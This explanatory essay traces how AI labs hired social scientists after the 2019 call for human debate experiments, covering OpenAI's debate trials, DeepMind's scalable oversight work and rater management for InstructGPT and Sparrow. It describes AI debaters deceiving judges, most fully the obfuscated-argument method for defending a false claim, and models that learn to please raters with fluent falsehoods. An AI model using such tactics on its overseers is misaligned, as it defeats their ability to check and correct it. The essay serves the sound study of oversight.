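# Where social scientists hired by AI labs ended up working

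## What the 2019 call asked social scientists to do

AI labs, the companies that build large general-purpose AI systems, employ economists, psychologists, political scientists and other social scientists. Two OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, made an early and unusually specific argument for hiring them in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in the online journal Distill in February 2019. Several proposed methods for keeping advanced AI safe rely on people to judge what the AI produces. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to run experiments that would show how well people do this and how to help them do it better.

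### Why the judge's reliability is a safety question

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want in rules precise enough for a computer. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell illustrated this problem with the rule that one should not harm someone needlessly. Pushing someone to the ground breaks the rule if it happens during a handshake, but not if a car is about to hit them. People see the difference at once, but spelling it out for every case is harder.

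The alternative is to let the system learn from people's answers. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, April 2019), a slide talk, describes the method. Researchers ask people many questions about what is good, train a model called the reward predictor to mimic the answers, and then train the AI system to score well with the reward predictor. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard part of how labs train chatbots.

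In this scheme, everything the system learns about good and bad comes from the people answering. If they prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the predictor learns to predict that preference and the system learns to produce fluent wrong answers, even without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell write that such a system may have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best".

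People give bad answers when they are biased, lack knowledge, or have too little time to work the problem through. This becomes a bigger problem as AI systems get stronger. Askell gave the example of an AI that runs a large set of industrial robots, whose overall performance no single person could assess. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Many of the tasks people now give to AI have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), so a person still has to check the output even though AI has improved.

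### Debate, with a holiday as the example

Debate is one method of scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, and the two take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents improve by playing against each other, as Go programs do.

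Irving and Askell illustrated the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Red, answers Alaska, and the other, Blue, answers Bali. The judge has a sense of which place sounds nicer but knows little about either trip. Red objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no further reply, so Bali wins.

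Red could instead have argued that Bali is too hot. Blue might have replied that the judge prefers heat to cold, Red that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue that it is January, in which case Red would also have lost. If Red is good at choosing its strongest argument and still loses on passports, the judge can take the loss as evidence that Red's other arguments would have failed too, so the judge reads one short exchange instead of a huge tree of possible ones.

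Irving explained why debate uses an opponent in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). People can judge some things they can't do themselves. Irving, for example, is bad at gymnastics but can recognise a graceful flip. Other answers look fine but have a hidden flaw that the judge sees only once someone points it out. Sometimes the objection is also hard to assess. A reply to it may then settle the matter, and the exchange can continue until it reaches a fact the judge can look up. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

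The bet had some support from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both sides play perfectly, debate lets this judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Theorists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could solve alone. But the result is an analogy, as its inventors said, and it assumes the judge makes no mistakes when checking the last step.

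OpenAI also ran a small test without people, described in *AI safety via debate* (2018), its announcement of the method. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two agents take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The honest agent won 88.9% of the games. That is a large gain for a weak judge, but a classifier has no prejudices to exploit, and the researchers conceded in the same announcement that humans "might simply be poor judges".

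### Strong judges, weak judges

Irving and Askell thought debate could amplify a judge's inclinations, good or bad. They cited a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, varying whether the name sounded white or African American. The name alone changed the chance of a callback. If an employer is judging a debate, one debater can point out that the employer is reacting to the name. An employer who would rather be fair will correct for this and make a better judgement than they would have made alone. But an employer who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it, and training will then produce debaters who are very good at confirming prejudice.

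So they expected a threshold of ability and good will in the judge, above which debate would remove errors and below which it would add to them. They said this was an intuition. The range between those two outcomes might be wide, or the threshold might differ for each question, in which case there is no single answer to whether people in general are good enough judges.

Irving guessed that people are close to the threshold. His slides gave a historical argument: life evolved slowly for about four billion years, then humans took over the planet in some 70,000, as if they had just crossed a threshold in reasoning. The argument is thin, and he presented it as little more than an educated guess. He had also tried to derive threshold behaviour from mathematical models of the game, but no version satisfied him, which left experiment. One idea was to reward successful lies more than successful honesty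 and keep raising the reward to see when honesty starts to lose.

### Letting people play the machines

In 2019 no language model could debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which two people would play the AI debaters and a third would judge. These would be social science experiments that required no machine learning expertise to run. Each would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge.

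Testing whether honesty wins debates takes a lot of work because the debaters need to be skilled. Most people have little practice at lying, so if the experimenter picks debaters at random, honesty may win only because the liars were bad at it. The experimenter has to train debaters and let them practise against each other before measuring how well the judges do. A new task may require new debaters.

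The choice of task is the other difficulty. Irving and Askell drew up nine criteria, and four of them do most of the work:

- The experimenter must know the true answer independently of the debate, since otherwise there is nothing to score the judge against. Experimenters call this ground truth.
- A false answer has to be plausible. If the truth is obvious, honesty wins and the experiment teaches nothing.
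- The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge could simply answer directly.
- There should be no "tells". Human liars give themselves away by tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time they take to invent something, and an AI would not.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" also asked for debate experiments in which the full arguments were too long to write out, the judge could check some of the facts, and there were enough questions and people for statistical analysis. Known biases and realistic subject matter were desirable but not required.

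These criteria conflict, because questions with known answers tend to be easy and questions with plausible false answers tend to be hard. Experts know more than a lay judge, but they are scarce and may not be good at lying. Ethical bias shows up most on subjects where people disagree, but on those subjects the experimenter has trouble saying which answer is right.

Two informal trials at OpenAI ran into this problem. In one, two debaters could see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. The debaters described parts of the picture, truthfully or not, and each could reveal one real pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each side 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. In the other trial, experts in theoretical computer science debated before a layperson, who misunderstood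 the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because they could not see it. In a later debate on quantum computing, the researchers let the judges ask questions, and every judge picked the honest side. Irving and Askell did not count any of these results as data.

Their measure of success was whether the debater telling the known truth won. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. A judge may therefore verify the right claim but still adopt an interpretation that the debater chose strategically. An experiment that scores only whether the verdict is correct would miss this.

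### The seven questions

Irving and Askell named seven things that they thought only experiments on people could settle. In short form:

1. How good are people as judges without any selection or training?
2. Can we tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does the ability to judge carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can we train people to judge better?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well?
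6. Can we restrict debates so that they are easier to judge?
7. Do people judge better when they work together?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting was the model for much of this. His Good Judgment Project found amateurs, the "superforecasters", who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Practice and working in teams helped them. Irving and Askell hoped "superjudges" might exist as well.

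Whether judges' skill transfers between subjects matters more than its place in the list suggests. Debate is meant for questions nobody knows the answer to, where the experimenter cannot check the judge, so trust in the verdict has to come from performance on other subjects. For the same reason, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asked for a way to pick good judges without known answers, although testing that method does require them.

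The threshold also applies to groups, where it can be calculated. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

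Irving and Askell did not need every answer to be favourable. They said they were doing engineering, so they could train judges, drop bad ones, or keep AI systems away from questions that people judge badly. Finding that one format of debate beats another would be useful even if nobody could say how reliable either would be with future AI. A clear failure would also be useful, since it would leave time to try something else. They worried most that a method would succeed in experiments but later fail with real AI debaters. They also limited the problem to one person's values at a time because they thought this was hard enough already, so the seven questions did not cover how to combine the values of many people.

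### The people OpenAI wanted

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement published with the paper on 19 February, said the company planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time. It listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as relevant fields, and neuroscience and law as neighbouring ones. The job was fairly narrow for such a broad list. Askell had told the London audience that she wanted people who could run experiments and analyse the data, and mentioned experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists. The announcement did not say how many people OpenAI would hire. Two months later, Irving's slides still described the company as "actively trying to hire".

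OpenAI researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led it, and the group continued to meet regularly.

Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take anywhere from a few thousand to tens of thousands of people, who would answer questions or judge debates millions or perhaps tens of millions of times in total. Askell described a pool of judges selected and trained for the work, rather than an anonymous online crowd. Many researchers would have to find out how to select and train these judges.

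### How to trace what came of it

No lab seems to publish a headcount by discipline. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had only a rough estimate even for safety staff as a whole. The remaining sources are paper authorship, team pages, job advertisements and press reports, all of which leave some people out.

Authorship is probably the best of these, because a paper ties a name to a piece of work. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) took 103,314 AI papers and classed each author as a computer scientist, a natural scientist, or a social scientist or humanities scholar, based on the fields of their earlier publications. Applied to a lab, this method would count a psychologist who has only published at computing conferences as a computer scientist. It would also miss any work the company doesn't publish. *Why tech companies are poaching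 top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported a second-hand account of such work from Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Carson said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish.

Comparing the output of different labs is riskier, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a blog post on a company's front page. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, used a language model to classify the labs' publications by title, and warned that the results for Google DeepMind are not directly comparable with those for OpenAI and Anthropic.

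Job advertisements show whom a lab intends to hire, but not how many people it hires. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, but they cautioned that a single listing can lead to one hire, ten or none. Advertisements are better evidence of what a job involves. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI* role covers scalable oversight and asks for experience with machine learning tools, along with an interest or background in cognitive science, computational linguistics, human-computer interaction or the social sciences. Because an interest is enough, whoever gets the job may have no social science degree. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* is also on a safety team, but the role focuses on how AI affects society and how the public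 can influence a model's values.

Press reports and outsiders' lists are more likely to include well-known people. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations*, a running list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, depends on announcements and what readers happen to know.

Even with a complete staff list, counting social science degrees would miss some people who worked on the call's questions, because people often work outside the field they trained in. Irving and Askell, who wrote the 2019 paper, were not social scientists. Irving has a doctorate in computer science and Askell has one in philosophy. Askell told her audience that philosophy is less useful for running social science experiments than one might think. But the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet of conference biographies, describes her as working on how to find and train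 good human judges of debate. The same booklet lists Elizabeth Barnes, who had studied computer science at Cambridge. By the end of 2019, Barnes was a main researcher on OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, which took up the call's questions about human judges, according to Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup*.

AI labs have also hired social scientists to do social science that falls outside the 2019 call. Tiku reported that since May 2026 Google has hired the economist Alexander Imas, and Anthropic has hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. They study how AI affects jobs, which none of the call's seven questions covers.

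## The oversight posts that were created at OpenAI and DeepMind

The 2019 call led to a small team at OpenAI and, three years later, an advertised post for a cognitive scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. The OpenAI team, Reflection-Humans, ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, and several contractors helped as debaters. In the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving told Filan that he had hired Barnes to do the human experiments.

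Barnes and Christiano explained the team's aim using the example of a physicist who answers a layperson's questions. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to be lazy or wrong in ways that the layperson won't notice. An AI that knows more physics than its raters is in the same position. Rules that get honest answers out of the physicist might also work for training the AI. If no rules work on the physicist, training an AI on human ratings will probably fail too once the AI knows enough.

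### From an online crowd to better judges

The first design was close to an ordinary psychology experiment. Two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the researchers showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They planned to compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The first was how often the workers were right before reading anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was how often they were right after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. Researchers now call this kind of baseline consultancy.

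The workers hurried through the tasks, even when the team screened for able workers. So the team switched to smart, motivated judges, who could ask the debaters questions. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. That made it hard to blame the early failures on careless workers.

The team then stopped trying to show a statistically significant gain over a baseline and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. An AI trained to win debates will look for any loophole in the rules, so honesty needs a large and systematic advantage, and a gain of a few percentage points would be weak evidence of one. The new target was also much quicker to check, so the researchers could change the rules more often.

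But the two posts in which Barnes and Christiano described the project give no figure for how often judges met the target, so nobody else can compare a new set of rules with theirs. The team also did most of its testing in-house, and in at least one debate Barnes argued both sides. When Filan (2021) interviewed her on the same podcast, she said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing. She had people play the debate strategically, watched what went wrong and changed the rules. This was closer to debugging than to the carefully designed experiments Irving and Askell had asked for.

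### An ice cube with a bubble in it

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to say whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts.

The water level doesn't change when the ice melts, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing. The question suited the team because the debaters understood the answer well and the judges found it confusing. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys, worked less well because the team found videos showing what happens but no explanation that its debaters could defend. Some other questions seemed fine until someone tried to build the dishonest case and found that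 the wording allowed a reasonable argument for another answer.

In free-form debates, the dishonest side could avoid the point. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question back. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by breaking the problem down in a misleading way early on, then making claims that were each true.

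The team's first remedy was recursion, which narrows a debate step by step:

1. Each debater makes an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether.
2. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. A debater who faces an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and the process repeats up to a set number of rounds.
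5. The judge decides who won the last round, and that settles the entire debate.

To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The idea was that a false argument must contain a false step, and the honest debater could keep steering the debate towards it until the judge had only a small, specific claim to check.

The short statements created a new problem because they could be ambiguous. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes from the ice, the ice sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the water pushed aside by the ice and air together, which doesn't increase, or by the ice alone, which does increase but doesn't make anything spill. When challenged on displacement, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice alone, and when challenged on spilling, the ice and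 air together. Explaining the switch takes more words than the honest debater has, and judges didn't reliably follow the explanation.

Cross-examination remedied this by letting a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. In the ice example, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy answers that it includes only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy answers that it includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

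The rule that seemed most promising for AI requires a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. People can't be copied, so the team could only imitate the rule, which was awkward for a programme that used people to stand in for machines. The team worked around this by going back whenever a debater gave an answer that the opponent hadn't expected, fixing the answer, and replaying the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another version, a teammate who had left the room would answer in place of the earlier copy, but the team hadn't tried it when Barnes and Christiano wrote up the work.

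In theory, cross-examination made debate a good deal more powerful, raising its limit from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, provided a computer with exponential time could check them. Barnes and Christiano also had the impression, though no more than that, that cross-examination helped in their practice debates.

### Obfuscated arguments

In one of the debates where Barnes played both sides, the question was which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, the water must go equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. She argued dishonestly for one pipe using Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, and then couldn't find the mistake as the honest debater, though she was fairly sure the argument was wrong.

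By December 2020 the project's main finding was the obfuscated argument problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. The dishonest debater can't locate it either, so questioning them doesn't reveal it.

They gave a simple example using RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which. A dishonest debater says it has no factors, and splits this into two claims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but to say which, they would need to know something about the factors, which nobody can find.

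Barnes and Christiano also described a general method for defending a false claim, F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Each claim can be split in the same way using a new uncertain statement, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. The honest debater has to guess which branch to attack, and a judge who follows one path to the end will almost always reach a true claim, in which case the dishonest debater wins.

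A judge who distrusts every long argument in which nobody can find the flaw may also reject honest arguments, which can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics problems, each with around 30 steps and less than half of the argument written out. At the ends of the branches the two debaters barely disagreed. Where they differed most, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

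As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. This is worrying, but the finding covers only a small set of questions in one subject, and the people who built the arguments knew what they were looking for. A commenter asked whether the researchers had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the reply was that they had not done so systematically. It is also less clear how much the trick helps a dishonest debater in free-form debate, where easier tricks are available.

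The theoretical loss was still large. The PSPACE and NEXP results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. Roughly, these are problems for which someone can write out a proof of manageable length and a computer can check it quickly with the help of some random choices. Debate could still help a judge with an argument too long to read, but the promise of testing an enormous argument by looking at one path through it no longer held for many arguments.

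Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier as a theoretical one. The debates between people showed that it also came up in ordinary language, on questions from a popular physics book. The 2019 paper had said that a clear failure would be worth having early, so by that standard this was a success for human experiments.

The obfuscated argument problem also reduced the role of experiments on people, because a better judge doesn't help much if neither debater can find the mistake in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano had become interested in a different approach, in which people would check how a model generalises from its training data instead of debating each answer. They thought theory or machine learning experiments would probably suit this approach better than experiments on people. Mathematicians also began studying the obfuscated argument problem. *Debate, Oracles,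 and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) starts from the fact that a computation can be short when written in steps an AI can judge but impossibly long in steps a human can judge. Natural ways of using the short version to explore the long one run into the same problem.

OpenAI's hiring had already shifted to machine learning roles before the December post. In October 2020, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* advertised two such roles on the Reflection team. The team put 60% of its work into training models on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, mainly summarising more text than a rater has time to read. Another 20% was split between conceptual research and debates between people. Barnes told Filan that by April 2021 she had stopped working on debate and Christiano was starting his own research organisation.

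### DeepMind's cognitive scientist

Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. He told Filan in 2022 that he was still working towards debate but hadn't yet put together a system for long, multi-round debates. In the original design, the judge stayed silent until the end. Irving now thought this was plainly wrong, because people need to ask questions and say what they think so far in case they have misunderstood.

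In May 2022 DeepMind advertised for a research scientist in cognitive science on his team, in a post called *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. After OpenAI's own, this job is the closest match to the 2019 call that any lab is known to have advertised. The scientist would lead experiments involving only people, or the human part of experiments that combined people and machines. Applicants needed a record of research in cognitive science but no experience with machine learning, though they had to be keen to work with people who had it.

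Two months later, Gates (2022) published a less encouraging account on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a title that begins *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. Vael Gates has a doctorate in computational cognitive science and had run experiments with thousands of participants, so was almost exactly the sort of person the call was aimed at. Gates guessed that there were between zero and two such jobs a year. Gates argued that readers had taken the call's title to mean social scientists in general, when it described a few very good quantitative cognitive scientists who could program.

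Gates had also heard from a DeepMind applicant whose early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on human subjects. This is a secondhand account of one person's experience, and later interviews may have been different. If it was typical, a psychologist who relied on the advertisement could have been rejected before anyone looked at their experiments. Gates found the interviews unsurprising for a job like this, but thought most people would not expect them.

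The estimate is a guess too, and Gates put a question mark after it, but it fits the few employers Gates could name: OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought. Ought, a nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether people could solve a hard problem in pieces when each person saw only one piece. Barnes said in her interview with Filan that such experiments are harder to organise than debate, because splitting a question into 30 parts takes 30 people, while a debate takes three. The OpenAI researchers discussed their work with the Ought team and thanked Stuhlmüller in their writeup.

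DeepMind seems to have filled its post, or at least to have hired someone who fits it. Sophie Bridgers introduced herself in a July 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, as a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team with a background in cognitive science. She has a doctorate in psychology from Stanford, according to *Sophie Bridgers*, an Early Childhood Cognition Lab profile from her time as a postdoctoral fellow there. She had studied how people exploit loopholes, as when a child told to leave nothing on the floor piles every toy on the bed. The computer science index dblp lists papers by her on loopholes up to 2023 and one on persuasive AI in 2024. That timing is plausible for someone hired through the 2022 advertisement, but she didn't say in the talk whether she had answered it.

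Her work was recognisably the kind the call had described, except that by 2024 people no longer had to play the part of the AI. Her team built an AI assistant that searched for evidence and wrote a report on whether a model's statements were true. Raters then judged the statements with and without the report. The team designed the study so that the assistant was better at checking facts than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The experts could then supply the ground truth, and the team could test whether raters and assistant together came close to it.

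Bridgers warned that raters may do better on average with the assistant but worse than they would alone on the cases where it is wrong, because they trust it too much. They may also ignore it when it is right. Her team was trying different ways of presenting the assistant's input, including one that gave the reasons for opposing verdicts, as in a debate. She had no results to share at that point. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues published an account of the work that December, based on research by a team of six.

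### What the four people did next

Before joining OpenAI, Barnes was a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. After OpenAI, she founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. This is safety work, but it mainly studies the model's ability rather than the judge's.

Ouyang went further into training models on human feedback. An online bibliography, *Long Ouyang*, lists papers on learning to summarise from feedback in 2020, summarising whole books in 2021, and training language models to follow instructions in 2022. Ouyang returned to the question of how to support a judge in another 2022 paper, on models that criticise their own answers to help human evaluators.

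Askell was not one of the team's main researchers. She worked on debate from OpenAI's policy team, according to her website's *About Me* page, and also measured how well people do on tasks given to AI. In 2019 she was asking how to find people whose judgement could train an AI. She then joined Anthropic to work on alignment, and much of her later work has been to write down what the AI should value. According to Lawfare, which interviewed her on its podcast, she leads Anthropic's personality alignment team and is the primary author of Claude's constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words about the model's values and character.

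Irving stayed closest to the original problem. According to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, he led OpenAI's Reflection team, then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, and then served as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 2026 he co-founded the research organisation Resolution and became its chief scientist, as 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed him. The emphasis has moved far since 2019. According to its launch post, Resolution is betting on theory and automated research because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

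## Human data teams and the management of raters

When a lab trains a chatbot on people's preferences, someone has to recruit those people, tell them what to look for and check their work. Labs call them raters or AI trainers, and call what they produce human data. Much of the work of managing raters resembles applied behavioural science, because a psychologist who runs surveys also has to recruit suitable participants, word the questions well and check whether the answers are reliable.

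Long Ouyang, one of the main researchers in OpenAI's debate experiments, was the first author of an influential paper on this kind of work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Askell and Christiano were co-authors. The paper describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that the team trained to follow instructions. The model is long out of date, but the paper describes in detail how a lab chose its raters and used their answers.

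### Choosing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs by quality and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI wanted a team that could judge such speech for many groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria.

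The researchers had flagged and ranked the same material themselves, and they scored candidates by how often their answers matched. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and an average score of six out of seven for the written replies. The test therefore selected people who judged as the researchers did. That is reasonable for sensitive speech, where a better standard is hard to find. But Irving and Askell had wanted people who were good at telling which answer is true, and a candidate who noticed a mistake the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

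Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, then Americans, at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful rater could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages. The researchers also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to guess how someone would use it. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated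 a protected group.

### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article. The model writes between four and nine answers. The rater scores each one from one to seven and answers a list of yes-or-no questions about it, then ranks the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking is much quicker than comparing each pair separately, since ranking four answers yields up to six pairs and ranking nine yields up to 36.

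One of the paper's pictures of the rating screen shows candidate summaries of an article about parrots. One describes how parrots mimic human speech, and another says they can understand numbers up to six. Both read well enough that a rater who doesn't check them against the article could easily prefer the one the model made up.

The rankings then go into the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For two answers, A and B, it predicts the chance that a rater prefers A:

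P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is about 73%. If the rater chose A, training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, training pushes them towards each other nearly three times as hard, because the prediction was further off. Over many comparisons, the gap between two scores comes to reflect how often raters prefer one kind of answer to the other. The calculation has no separate term for whether the answer is true.

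OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It then trained InstructGPT on some 256,000 attempts at answering prompts, which the reward model scored without any rater reading them. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A separate group of raters, who hadn't produced any of the training data, had similar preferences. This suggests that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the 40 original raters, though it may have learned quirks that both groups shared.

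### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind asked raters a different kind of question about Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Irving helped supervise the project. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether Sparrow had.

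The researchers tested whether asking raters about specific rules worked better than asking about harm in general. They collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier chatbot. In about half, raters tried to make it break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to get it to say anything harmful. Other raters then judged all the conversations against both the specific rules and a general rule about harm.

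Percentage agreement can mislead because violations are uncommon. Two raters who each flag one conversation in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. The researchers therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.53 when they combined the answers about specific rules, but 0.37 when they asked about harm in general.

Raters given specific rules also found problems they would otherwise have missed. People rarely tried to get financial advice unless that was their assigned rule, even though the general instructions listed it as an example. A classifier trained on the answers about specific rules ranked a conversation that broke a rule above one that didn't 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general classifier. The general question was still useful, since raters' answers to it identified at least 19 conversations with harms that none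 of the specific rules covered.

This finding about how to question people bears on the 2019 paper's question of what people judge well, but the experiment measured whether raters agreed with each other, without independent answers to compare their judgments with. Raters had judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by the quoted source, but the source could be wrong. To check factual accuracy, some of the Sparrow researchers looked up the claims in a small set of conversations themselves, and found that about 80% of Sparrow's answers were true or mostly true.

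Glaese and colleagues called for more cognitive science and cited Irving and Askell. They left open how specific the rules should be. Narrow rules seem easier to apply, but nobody can keep many in mind, so the researchers gave each rater at most five per conversation. They also had to protect raters from upsetting material, and they collected less data on rules about insults and stereotypes, among others. They thought this was one reason training did little to stop Sparrow from breaking those rules.

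### What agreement can show

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To see what this could mean, suppose that one of two answers is really better, and that two raters each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. Both are right about 70% of the time and both are wrong about 3%. The calculation is approximate for InstructGPT because its raters could also declare a tie.

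Agreement also depends on the number of options. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and fell equally on the two wrong answers, each rater was right about 81% of the time, so the two groups may have been about equally good.

The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 16% of the time but still agree 73% of the time. One might dismiss this case, since few people are that bad at ordinary questions. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem.

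In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, the worse answer is better written in 30, and every rater picks it. In the other 70, the raters make independent mistakes and are each right 74% of the time. Any two raters agree on all of the first 30 and about 43 of the rest, so agreement is again 73%. But each rater is right only about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance.

Hiring more raters helps when their mistakes are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. If every rater gets the same 30 of 100 comparisons wrong, the majority will be right on at most 70, however many raters there are.

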